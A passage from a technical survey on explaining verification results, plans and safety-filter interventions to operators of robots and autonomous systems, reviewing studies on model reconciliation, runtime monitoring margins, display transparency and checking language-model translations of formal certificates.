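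The numbers of cases behind these percentages are unclear. In a 2018 technical report on the same studies, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues count 382 cases that required explanations, 25 with a compromise plan and 40 with a plan that matched the participant's map. These add up to 447, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would produce only 324.

The technical report also shows how much plan cost rises when the robot avoids explanations by doing what the operator expects. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that needed no explanation cost 16, almost three times as much as the best ones.

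### From the best plan to any conclusion

An operator may doubt a verdict rather than a plan. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, extend the method to any conclusion that follows from the robot's model. They represent what the robot and the operator know as two sets of logical formulas, KB_R and KB_H. The conclusion q follows from KB_R but not from KB_H. An explanation consists of formulas to add, ε⁺, and formulas to remove, ε⁻, such that

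(KB_H \ ε⁻) ∪ ε⁺ ⊨ q.

Here \ means "without", ∪ joins two sets, and ⊨ means that q follows from the result.

In the nine-cell warehouse, an operator who believes that every move ends in the cell the robot was aiming for will conclude from the counterexample that the robot never enters the human zone. An explanation of this kind would add "a move north from cell 8 can end in cell 9" to the operator's beliefs and remove "every move ends where the robot was aiming". Comparing against the operator's beliefs would therefore have found the fact that the four sentences by Feng and colleagues leave out.

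Vasileiou and colleagues tested their explanations on plans for a delivery truck that uses fuel. They recruited 100 people, gave them a flawed description of the task and asked them to make a plan. Half then saw an explanation that showed the wrong actions in red and included an animated map. Everyone then tried to correct their plans. The researchers left out of the analysis 28 people whose plans didn't work under the flawed description or didn't need correcting.

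Of the 35 people who saw the explanation, 32 corrected their plan, compared with 9 of 37 in the other group, a difference of 67 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 50 to 84). The exclusions can't account for this difference, because counting everyone excluded as a failure would still give rates of 64 and 18 per cent. The group with explanations also correctly answered an average of 6 out of 8 questions about them.

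The other group never received the missing information, however, so the experiment shows that people can use a correction, but not that choosing corrections by comparing models works better than another kind of explanation. The researchers also wrote the text of the explanation by hand, so the result doesn't cover automatically generated wording.

### Pictures or text

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of presenting the same corrections. Participants planned how to deliver a package by truck and aeroplane, using a description with one mistake. For some, the description left out the rule that aeroplanes can fly only between hubs, and for others it put the package in the wrong place. Participants then received a correction either as text alone or as text with a map of the vehicles and a diagram of what each action requires. They answered seven questions about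 the correction and tried to fix their plans.

The researchers recruited 200 people and kept 170 after removing those who failed the first planning task or the attention checks. The picture group answered an average of 5.40 questions correctly, compared with 4.76 for the text group (p = 0.022). In the picture group, 70.1 per cent fixed their plans, compared with 62.7 per cent in the text group, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.303).

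Kumar and colleagues expect the second difference to become significant in a larger study. If the true rates match those they observed, a study would need more than 600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They also found that the benefit was larger among people with a background in computer science. Readers can calculate the results for everyone else from the published totals.

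| Background | Measure | Pictures and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Fixed the plan | 80% (24 of 30) | 59% (24 of 41) |
| Computer science | Questions right, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Other | Fixed the plan | 65% (37 of 57) | 67% (28 of 42) |
| Other | Questions right, out of 7 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Most operators are closer to the second group, where pictures made almost no difference. The groups are small and the study wasn't designed to compare them, so pictures could still help operators. But the overall result comes mainly from people who may already have been used to such diagrams.

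Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still failed to fix their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors and conclude that the questions measure understanding better than the plans do. The result could equally mean that people can answer questions about a correction without being able to use it, which would be a problem for operators because they have to use it.

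### Guessing what the operator believes

In both delivery experiments, the researchers knew what participants had wrong because they had written the mistake into the description participants received. They excluded people who couldn't make a working plan from that description, since those people might not have believed it. With real operators, the program has to estimate what they believe, which Kumar and colleagues call an open problem.

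Search and rescue is one of the easier cases, because the robot and its operator start with the same floor plan. The program can assume the operator doesn't know anything the robot has discovered since then. That assumption fails once the operator has another source of information. If the firefighter mentions the collapsed wall before the robot sets off, the shortest explanation in the example fails.

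One solution is to keep several candidate models and find an explanation that works for all of them. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conformant explanation. If the operator may or may not know about the collapsed wall, mentioning both the north corridor and the far door of the store room covers both possibilities. However, some operators will read a correction they didn't need, and with many candidates the explanation could approach a list of every difference.

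The program could instead ask the operator a question and choose the explanation based on the answer, which Sreedharan and colleagues call a contingent explanation. An operator who doesn't know about the wall would need only the correction about the north corridor. But asking "Did you know that the store-room wall has collapsed?" would tell the operator about the collapse, and the operator would then need the longer explanation. Asking "Which other routes could the robot take?" could show whether the operator knows about the collapse without revealing it, but an operator in a hurry may not want to answer.

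People can also hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, give each formula in the operator's model a weight. A weight of 2 makes a situation that fits the formula e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one that differs only in breaking it. The explanation must then satisfy two conditions:

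P(q | ε⁺) > P(q) and P(ε⁺ | ¬ε⁻) > P(ε⁺).

The first requires that the added facts make the conclusion more probable to the operator. The second requires that those facts become easier to believe once the operator gives up the conflicting belief ε⁻.

An abstract example from the paper can be applied to the damaged building. The operator probably believes that the door to the north corridor is open and that an open door means a clear corridor. Each belief has a weight of 2. The robot has found the door open but the corridor blocked. The program doesn't know whether the operator thinks the south route is best, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the operator does. This would rise to 1 if the operator accepted that the north corridor is blocked and that this makes the south route best. But the operator's other beliefs give that statement a probability of only about 0.10. If the operator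 stops believing that an open door means a clear corridor, the probability rises to 0.5. A good explanation would therefore be "The north corridor is blocked, even though its door is open."

The calculation shows which objection to answer, but someone has to give the program the weights in advance. Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method on benchmark problems, but not on people.

Recent work uses language models to estimate the operator's beliefs. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that robots that help people with daily tasks can't rely on them to describe everything they believe. Instead, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's data to predict where the user's beliefs differ from the data. For example, an operator who asks why the robot isn't taking the north corridor probably thinks it is clear.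 However, without an explicit model of the operator, no planner can check whether the robot's plan is the best one under the operator's corrected beliefs, so this approach loses the guarantee that made the original method attractive.

The robot could also be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot can explain only what its model contains, whether or not that model is accurate. If its sensors mistake a plastic sheet for rubble, it will try to correct an operator who rightly believes that the corridor is clear. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other. For a verified system, accepting a correction from the operator would also change the model that was verified, so the verifier would have to run again before anyone relied on the result.

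Even when the robot is right, the operator may be able to change the situation. Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, combines the correction with advice on what would make the operator's preferred plan the best one. In the damaged building, the robot could respond, "The north corridor is blocked. If your team clears it, the robot can go that way." In a study of 90 people, Caglar compared this combination with the correction alone and the advice alone. The three groups differed significantly only in their ratings of how clear the response was and how easily they could act on it.

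## Explaining control decisions while the system is running

Once a robot is moving, its operator may have only seconds to read an explanation. The robot may also meet conditions that the verified model left out, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot's behaviour against a rule as sensor readings arrive. Unlike a verifier, a monitor checks only what the real robot has done so far.

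A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. In the nine-cell warehouse, it could count failed moves. If well over one in ten failed, it could alert the operator that the earlier verdict no longer applies.

### The margin by which a robot keeps a rule

An STL monitor can return both whether the robot's behaviour satisfies the rule and by what margin. This margin, called the robustness, is negative if the behaviour breaks the rule.

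Suppose a robot must always stay at least 5 metres from a person. If d(t) is the distance at time t, the margin at that moment is d(t) − 5. For an "always" rule, the robustness is the smallest margin over the whole period:

ρ = min (d(t) − 5), taken over every time t in the period.

If the monitor measures distances of 9, 7 and 5.5 metres, the margins are 4, 2 and 0.5 metres, and the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.5 metres. An "eventually" rule takes the largest margin instead, because its condition has to hold only once. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

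An operator can use the number to see how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If each reading is wrong by less than 0.5 metres, the robot still kept its distance at those three moments. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.6 metres, the true distance may have been 4.9 metres, and nobody should rely on the "satisfied" verdict.

The value is also provisional if the rule covers a longer period, because later readings can lower the smallest margin but never raise it. The final robustness will be at most 0.5 metres, and it would be −5 metres if the robot touched the person. The message "Kept so far, closest approach 5.5 metres" is therefore more accurate than "satisfied".

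### What the margin hides

The readings 5.5, 7 and 9 metres also give a robustness of 0.5 metres, although that robot is moving away from the person. In the original order, with one second between readings, the gap shrinks by 2 metres and then by 1.5 metres. If it keeps closing at 1.5 metres per second, the robot will cross the limit in a third of a second. Even if the robot slows further and the gap shrinks by only 1 metre in the next second, the next reading will be 4.5 metres, which is below the limit.

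A single number can also make it hard to tell which rule is closest to failing. Suppose the robot must keep its battery at 20 per cent or more, and it is now at 20.3 per cent. Joining the two rules with "and" gives a robustness of min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3, which compares metres with percentage points and makes the battery look more urgent. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units but gives 0.1 for the distance and 0.015 for the battery, so the battery still looks more urgent. The time left before each limit is reached is easier to compare.

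| Rule | Margin now | Rate of change | Time left at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 metres from the person | 0.5 metres | −1.5 metres per second | 0.33 seconds |
| Battery at 20 per cent or more | 0.3 percentage points | −0.1 points per minute | 3 minutes |

These times are extrapolations, not verification results. The person could turn round or start running. A verifier could guarantee a minimum time only if someone supplied a limit on how fast people move.

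### When a safety filter changes the command

No operator can read a warning and act on it in a third of a second, so engineers may put a safety filter between the controller and the motors. The filter lets a command through if the robot will still be able to follow the rule afterwards. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that passes this test.

A simple filter could require that the margin never shrink by more than half in one second. The following table applies this filter to the robot above when the person stands still.

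| Distance (metres) | Margin (metres) | Speed requested (m/s) | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Speed sent to the motors (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The operator sees the robot slow down 7 metres from the person, with 2 metres to spare. A good message would be "Slowed from 1.5 to 1 metre per second. At the higher speed, the robot would have been too close to the person in 1.3 seconds." A program can calculate this contrastive explanation from the two commands. It would be false to say that the filter had just prevented a violation, because at the requested speed the robot would still have been 5.5 metres away one second later.

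The message is true only if the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second when the margin is 1 metre, the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second to satisfy the filter. If something blocks it, the filter has no acceptable command to send, and the operator needs to know that at once.

A filter can also make a robot look broken. If the destination is 4 metres from the person, the robot will creep towards the 5-metre line and never reach its destination. The autonomous car that stuttered in the middle of an intersection had a similar problem. Reporting every replaced command would send the operator a nearly identical message every second. A single message for the whole episode would be more useful if it explained the reason for the delay and what would end it, such as the person moving or a new destination.

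### Finding the reason for a decision

It is easy to explain a filter's intervention because the filter made the change and the program knows which rule it applied. Other decisions have several possible causes. A car may leave the motorway because of a traffic jam, because it needs fuel or because it has arrived. Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a four-stage process for working out which one applies:

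1. **Monitor:** record sensor readings, commands and the user's actions.
2. **Analyse:** decide whether anything needs explaining, either because someone has asked or because the behaviour is unusual.
3. **Build:** look up the causes in an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions.
4. **Explain:** put the result into a form that suits the person receiving it.

In their example, a car has to stop before some roadworks although the works are in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free. A controller at the roadworks has refused it entry because another car is coming through the narrow section and an emergency vehicle is approaching behind it. A driver who heard only about the first car would expect to move once it had passed, and would then be stopped again for no apparent reason.

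The explanation model could be a tree with the observed event at the top and possible causes below it. Each cause has a condition that the program can check and a prewritten sentence. Such a tree needs little or no change to the system it explains. Blumreiter and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations from such a tree improved operators' understanding of autonomous underwater vehicles. But its designers have to foresee every event. A model that the program can run forward is harder to build, but could also answer questions such as "When will I be able to pass?" With either type of model, the program can't explain an emergency manoeuvre by the car until someone adds that manoeuvre to the model.

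An explanation model written by hand may also disagree with the model that the verifier checked. To avoid this, *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) proposes extracting the explanation model from the verified one. The verified model is a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. Each transition has conditions and actions, and the conditions become the reasons for the actions. In the paper's example, a car may enter a crossing only if it has the highest priority and no other car's path conflicts with its own. A waiting driver could learn which of these conditions had failed.

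Engineers then hide whatever the operator doesn't need and add meaning that the automaton lacks. For example, the automaton may record only that the car brakes because a variable b must not exceed a constant c, so an expert has to add that c comes from a traffic rule. The proof does not cover this addition, so a mistake in it would give the operator a false reason for verified behaviour. Schwammberger and Klös describe the process but do not implement it.

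The messages combine what the car did with the reason, as in "The car braked because there is an obstacle ahead." This design is based on a study of semi-autonomous driving, in which drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason to messages that gave only the action, and drove better when given the reason. Drivers who received both drove most safely.

### New plans and learned controllers

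A robot may also drop its plan and make another. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, by Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, describes a program that reports such changes to the operator of an underwater inspection vehicle. When an action fails, the program retrieves the type of fault, how seriously it threatens the mission, and details such as a water leak. It then presents the new actions.

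The operator of a verified system also needs to know whether the verifier has checked the new plan, because the verdict on the old plan does not apply to the new one. While the check is running, the message should read "not yet checked", even if the plans differ by only one action.

Many controllers that learn from trial and error are neural networks, which contain no readable conditions to cite as reasons for a decision. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, instead explain a decision by looking for a similar situation in which the controller would have decided differently. They tested this on a simulated bicycle-hire scheme with five stations, where the controller moves bicycles to prevent shortages. They chose 100 situations in which the decision mattered a lot and compared four ways of finding a similar situation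 with a different decision.

| Method | Preparation | Average time per explanation | Realistic alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on past decisions | about 16 hours | under 1 millisecond | 82% |
| Search through future actions | none | 35 seconds | 100% |
| Search through changes to past actions | none | 71 seconds | 100% |
| Tree search from the current situation | none | 191 seconds | 100% |

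In 18 per cent of cases, the only method fast enough for a moving robot described an impossible situation, such as a station holding more bicycles than it has room for. A program could discard those answers with a simple check, but the operator would then have to wait or get no explanation. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 52 metres during the fastest search. The neural network learned from one controller's past decisions, so it would probably need retraining if that controller kept adapting.

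Gajcin and colleagues measured properties such as the speed and realism of their explanations, but these measurements do not show whether an operator could use the explanations. The explanations are also not verification results, because each describes one alternative situation in which the controller would act differently and does not establish what it would do in others.

### Whether an explanation is worth the delay

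Explanations take time to read, so in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) have the system decide whether to give one. They describe each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and the burden it imposes. An explanation can help the operator recognise a questionable decision, but it delays action and may also lead the operator to a bad judgement. The system uses probabilistic model checking to determine when an explanation would improve the overall outcome.

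The numbers in the following illustration are invented. An operator can override a controller that sometimes makes wrong decisions. Letting a wrong decision through costs 100 points, and overriding a right one costs 5 points. Without an explanation, the operator overrides 50 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the right ones. With an explanation, the figures are 80 per cent and 15 per cent. If the controller is wrong with probability q, the average cost per decision is

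q × (share of wrong decisions let through) × 100 + (1 − q) × (share of right decisions overridden) × 5.

| How often the controller is wrong | Cost without explanation | Cost with explanation, before any delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.94 |

With the less reliable controller, the explanation saves about 2.55 points per decision. If it takes 6 seconds to read, it is worth giving as long as each second of delay reduces that saving by less than about 0.43 points. With the more reliable controller, the explanation does harm even if reading it takes no time, because the needless overrides do more harm than the operator prevents by catching a few extra errors. Real operators would probably override less often as they came to know a reliable controller, which would change these figures.

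This arithmetic is enough for a single decision, but the choice is harder when a delay changes the situation in which the operator acts, or affects later decisions. The system can then treat "explain" as one more action in a probabilistic model, and a model checker can find the policy with the best expected result. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) describes a version in which the choice depends on the operator's capability and the cost of generating the explanation. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the approach with a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, where attackers flood the site with requests. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies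 it to industrial plants.

The weak point of this method is that someone has to estimate how much an explanation changes what the operator does. The model checker calculates exactly, but only from the probabilities it is given. If operators who received an explanation in the illustration caught 60 per cent of the wrong decisions instead of 80 per cent, the saving with the less reliable controller would fall from 2.55 points to 0.55. A delay penalty of a tenth of a point per second would then be enough to make the explanation a bad choice.

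To measure such effects, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the behavioural value of an explanation as the improvement it causes in people's decisions on a specified task. They also calculate the best performance that any decision-maker could reach with the explanation. If this limit is hardly better than what people achieve unaided, the explanation lacks useful information, and rewording it will not help. People who don't improve even though the limit is high are failing to use the information in the explanation.

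### Telling the operator earlier

A system can avoid part of the delay by preparing the operator before a decision is needed. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) models notifications that help a person understand the context of a task before it arrives. A probabilistic program determines when to send a notification and in what form. The paper illustrates the approach with people and robots delivering goods together.

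The separation rule shows how early such a notification may have to be. If the gap closes at 1.5 metres per second and the operator needs 6 seconds to read the message and act, the warning has to appear when the margin is still 9 metres, at a distance of 14 metres from the person. An alarm triggered at a margin of 0.5 metres would come too late for the operator to act, however clear its wording.

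Early warnings are also more often unnecessary, because the person may walk away or the robot may turn. If one warning in ten leads to a real task, the operator spends a minute reading warnings for each one that was needed. A short early notice, such as "Person ahead, 14 metres", would reduce this reading time. The system can explain any intervention by the filter once the robot has slowed down and the operator has time to read.

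### How much to show a supervising operator

Human-factors researchers have run experiments on how much of an automated system's reasoning a supervisor should see, which they call the system's transparency. The reasoning came from planning agents and collision-avoidance systems, not from formal verification, so the experiments can show how people cope with more information on the screen but not how they respond to a claim that something has been proved.

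In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants send several unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan and a second choice. Every participant worked with the agent at three levels of transparency, and the researchers compared performance, trust and workload across the levels. Using the same people at every level removes differences in skill between groups, but participants can carry over what they learned at one level to the next.

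Displays in this research often follow the three levels of situation awareness, starting with the agent's plan and then adding its reasons and its predictions or uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises two experiments with such displays. More transparency could improve performance and help people judge how far to trust the agent, and it did not necessarily increase workload. Participants rated their own workload, however, and these ratings may miss a few extra seconds of reading that would matter in an emergency.

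Participants also trusted the agents more as transparency increased, but adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. This is not necessarily a reason to leave that information out, since an operator who learns that a plan may fail has no reason to trust it more. For a verification result, the equivalent information would be the assumptions that might not hold.

Ship navigation is closer to the work of a real supervisor, because designers expect people on shore to monitor autonomous ships and take over when necessary. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They measured situation awareness, workload and performance separately, which is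 necessary because a display can improve one and worsen another.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred the layers of information that helped them predict what would happen next, but adding layers did not improve every level of situation awareness. They also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. That would be a serious drawback for an operator who must step in when the system is wrong, and asking people what they prefer would not reveal it. A safety filter could also make operators passive if its messages implied that it would always act in time.

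Some decisions may need no explanation because the operator can already see the reason. In a bridge simulator, Madsen and co-workers showed seven deck-officer students only a suggested route, drawn as a dotted red line on a second chart screen, to test whether they could make sense of it from the traffic around the ship. Seven students are too few to settle the question, and the answer will depend on what the operator can see. Someone in the warehouse can see the person the robot slowed down for, but someone supervising it from another building may need the message.

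## Putting the result into words without adding errors

A program can put a verification result into words by filling in fixed sentences or by using a language model to write new ones.

A template, like "The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨proposition⟩" in the warehouse example, has gaps that the program fills from the certificate, so the explanation can't contain a made-up cell or a misspelled cell name. But someone has to write a template for each type of result, and the program leaves out any fact the template has no gap for, such as a failed move in the warehouse example.

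A language model can describe a new type of result without a template, and its text usually reads well. However, it may misspell a name, drop an item from a long list or put an item in the wrong list. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) reports all three errors in texts by leading language models. If a text listed a cell from a robot's repeating loop as part of the path leading into the loop, the operator would think the robot passes through that cell once, when it actually keeps coming back.

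### One formula in ordinary English

Natural wording can also be ambiguous when every name in it is right. Take a rule for an emergency button:

□(button → ◇stopped).

Word for word, this means "At every moment, if the button is pressed, the robot is stopped then or at some later moment." Most people would prefer "When someone presses the button, the robot will stop", but the two sentences don't allow the same behaviour.

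| What the robot does | Formula | Natural sentence, as an operator would probably take it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops half a second after the press | satisfied | true |
| Stops an hour after the press | satisfied | false |
| Stops for one second, then drives on | satisfied | false |
| Ignores one press and stops after the next | satisfied | false |

A better version is "After someone presses the button, the robot will stop at some point, but this rule sets no time limit and does not require it to stay stopped." A template writer has to work out this wording only once, and every rule of the same form gets it. A language model may include the warning in one message and omit it from the next. Even this wording needs testing, because people in the earlier experiments judged specifications no better in English than in symbols.

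*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning assistant that depends on such translations. A language model translates the user's rules into LTL and then back into English, and the user ticks the rules that look right. One of VeriPlan's patterns pairs "When the morning alarm goes off, the coffee machine will start" with a formula of the same form as the button rule. A user would probably tick that sentence, although the formula would still be satisfied if the coffee machine started at midnight.

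Another pattern is for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m. Its formula is

□(Wednesday ∧ 6 p.m.) → ◇party.

The "always" applies only to the bracket before the arrow, so the party is required only if it is always Wednesday at 6 p.m. Any plan that lasts longer than that moment satisfies the formula, with or without a party. If the English version repeated the user's request, the user would approve a rule that doesn't require the party they asked for.

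Twelve people tried the assistant with and without its various features. Lee and colleagues collected ratings and interviews, which show what participants thought of the assistant but not whether they noticed wrong rules.

### Keeping the request out of the translation

To prevent this kind of echo, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) hides the request from the model that translates the formal specification into English. A second model then compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification described removing the last, so code that removed the last element passed verification. The first model correctly wrote that the specification removed the last element, so the second model detected the mismatch.

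Amster and colleagues tested this method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts. They scored it by averaging the share of matching pairs it accepted and the share of mismatched pairs it rejected. It scored 88 to 93 per cent, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw both texts and the same advice about harmless differences and common errors scored 83 to 89 per cent. Showing the request to the first model lowered the method's score by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

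The separate translation helped stronger judges less. In a version where the judge also saw the formal text, the strongest judge did about as well without the translation. The pairs came from textbook programs and mathematics competitions, so the scores may not carry over to rules for robots.

Another way to check a translation is to turn it back into the original form and check that the result means the same as the original. *VeriTrans* (2026) describes a system that measures how similar the words are, which does not test whether the meanings match. For example, "The robot enters the human zone" and "The robot never enters the human zone" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

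In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a language model to translate a rule into logic, then into English, then back into logic. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. According to a separate program, the meaning changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in the English versions of rules that failed the solver's check as in those that passed.

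*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a successful round trip does not always mean that the first translation was right. Both formulas can contain the same mistake.

### From certificate to text and back

A verification result is a better starting point for a round trip than a request in English, because the original is already formal and a program can compare it directly with what comes back. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at the bank J.P. Morgan, use three steps:

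1. A neural network turns the certificate C into an explanation. It copies state names from the certificate instead of spelling them out.
2. A second network, which receives only the explanation, reconstructs a certificate C′.
3. An ordinary program lists the facts in both certificates and compares them.

Each fact combines a role with a value, such as "third state on the path: cell 7". If F(C) is the set of facts in the original and F(C′) the set in the reconstruction, then

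soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|.

The two fractions have the same numerator, the number of facts that appear in both certificates. Soundness is therefore the proportion of reconstructed facts that are correct, and completeness is the proportion of original facts that appear in the reconstruction.

Suppose a verifier proves that a warehouse robot never leaves cells 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, but the explanation reads "The robot stays in cells 1, 2, 3 and 4." The original has five facts. The second network recovers four facts from the explanation, and three of them are correct. Soundness, the share of recovered facts that are correct, is 3/4. Completeness, the share of original facts that are recovered, is 3/5. The wrong fact about cell 4 would make a worker avoid a safe place, while the two missing facts could lead someone to stand in cell 5 or 6, where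 the robot may go.

In their main results, Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if the reconstruction contains no wrong facts. The example fails that test, but an explanation that mentioned only cell 1 would pass, with a completeness of 1/5.

### How the score reached 90 per cent

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the system on 420 certificates from financial compliance, with 35 in each of 12 categories. For comparison, they used GPT-4o, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 16 combinations of writer and reconstructor. The best combination used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles.

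| System | Explanations tried per certificate | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single configuration | 1 | 61.7% |
| Trained networks, best configuration for each category | 1 | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, choosing between configurations | up to 37 | 90.0% |
| Best pair of language models | 1 | 76.1% |

The 90.0 per cent depends on a selection step that the language models did not have. For some categories, the system uses one configuration chosen in advance. For the others, it generates an explanation with each of 37 configurations, reconstructs a certificate from each explanation and keeps the explanation with the highest completeness. The same kind of reconstruction and comparison then determines whether the chosen explanation counts as sound.

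Selecting explanations this way is legitimate in practice, because the program can check every attempt against the original certificate. But the score is no longer an independent measure of accuracy. Suppose the check wrongly passes 2 per cent of bad explanations. Among 37 independent bad explanations, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98³⁷ ≈ 53 per cent. Attempts by the same network resemble each other, so the real chance is probably smaller, but more attempts still give the check more chances to make a mistake.

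When each system produces only one explanation, the best language models score about 14 points higher than the best single configuration, but the selection step reverses this. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models could use the same kind of selection, but estimate that the 37 calls would take about 370 seconds and cost 74 cents per certificate. Their system takes 0.185 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 0.3 metres in that time, compared with 555 metres during 37 calls made one after another. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a small, fast model, but it doesn't show that such a model would still score higher if language models could also choose between several attempts.

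The comparison program also requires exact spelling. When one language model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" instead of "CounterpartyExposure", the program counted the capital P as an invented fact, though the difference would mislead no reader. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how many of the language models' failures were this trivial, so some of the gap may come from spelling errors that a simple program could correct.

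Their own system's 42 failures were more serious. In 20, a state appeared in the wrong part of the result. Another 14 left out states, which led to a wrong reconstruction, and 8 misdescribed the structure, for example by presenting a loop as the path leading to it. Most of the 42 had one wrong fact, but one can be enough to mislead an operator about where a robot will be.

Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0 per cent a lower bound because the second network made errors on 3.6 per cent of the reference explanations, which were correct. It would be a lower bound only if that network never reconstructed the right certificate from a wrong explanation. They checked that the network relies on the text rather than on a hidden code between the two networks. Shuffling the words reduced soundness from 61.7 to 6.2 per cent, and replacing them with random ones reduced it to zero. These tests rule out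 general reliance on a hidden code, but the network could still occasionally reconstruct the right certificate from a wrong explanation by chance.

The networks also benefited from familiar wording, because the reference explanations for their 5,841 training examples came from the same 48 templates as those used in testing. When the researchers tested them on templates left out of training, soundness fell to 82.4 per cent. The differences between categories are less certain than the totals, partly because the paper reports 29 out of 35 as 83 per cent in one category and 87 per cent in another.

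No formal experiment tested whether people understood the explanations. The owners of the compliance processes said the texts were understandable and suitable for reports. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would draw the right conclusions.

### What carries over to robots

Robots produce several of the same kinds of certificate, including paths, lassos and sets of states that the system never leaves. But the networks would need retraining, because their vocabulary consists of 207 names of compliance steps, about 330 English words and a few special symbols.

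Numbers are a harder problem. Rodriguez and colleagues excluded one type of certificate because the network could not reliably copy counts into the text, but an operator's message often depends on a number, such as a 0.3 limit on risk or a distance of 5 metres. Accuracy also fell for certificates with more than about 15 states spread over three or more sequences, and the largest warehouse counterexample described earlier had 99 cells.

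The checking method is easier to transfer than the networks. It requires a result that a program can break into facts, and a way to decide whether two sets of facts match. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using it for plans and safety filters, but they tested neither. For example, when the filter slowed a robot from 1.5 to 1 metre per second, a program could extract both speeds and the reason from the generated message and compare them with the filter's record.

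A template would work just as well for a message that simple, and it would not need such a check. Generated text is more useful when an operator asks a question that no template covers.

### Language models beside a verifier

*Model Visualization, Digest and Repair* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelWisdom, a tool for people who write models in TLA+, a formal language for describing systems. The tool draws the model's states, highlights those that break a rule and links each transition to the code behind it. Before a language model writes a summary, a program extracts the starting and final states, the loops and the most frequent transitions.

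In the demonstration, a can holds black and white beans. The developers deliberately changed an action so that it removed one white bean instead of two. ModelWisdom highlighted the violation, and a language model corrected the number and explained the repaired model. Extracting the structure first gives the language model accurate input, but nothing checks its summary. Chen and colleagues report only demonstrations, with no measure of the summaries' accuracy and no user study.

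A language model that can run the verifier can check its own predictions. *UPPAAi* (2026) describes a conversation in which someone new to verification asked Claude to explain a protocol that lets six processes take turns. Claude was connected to UPPAAL, a verifier for systems with clocks. Claude predicted that removing one time limit would let two processes in at once. UPPAAL showed that this still could not happen, but the changed protocol could now get stuck. Without the verifier, the newcomer would have received a plausible but false explanation. This single conversation doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

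Gross and Spieker (2026) measured this more systematically in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They gave three language models descriptions of seven MDPs, including a slippery grid and a pick-up and delivery task, and asked them questions such as which action was best or which of two states was safer. A probabilistic model checker calculated the correct answers.

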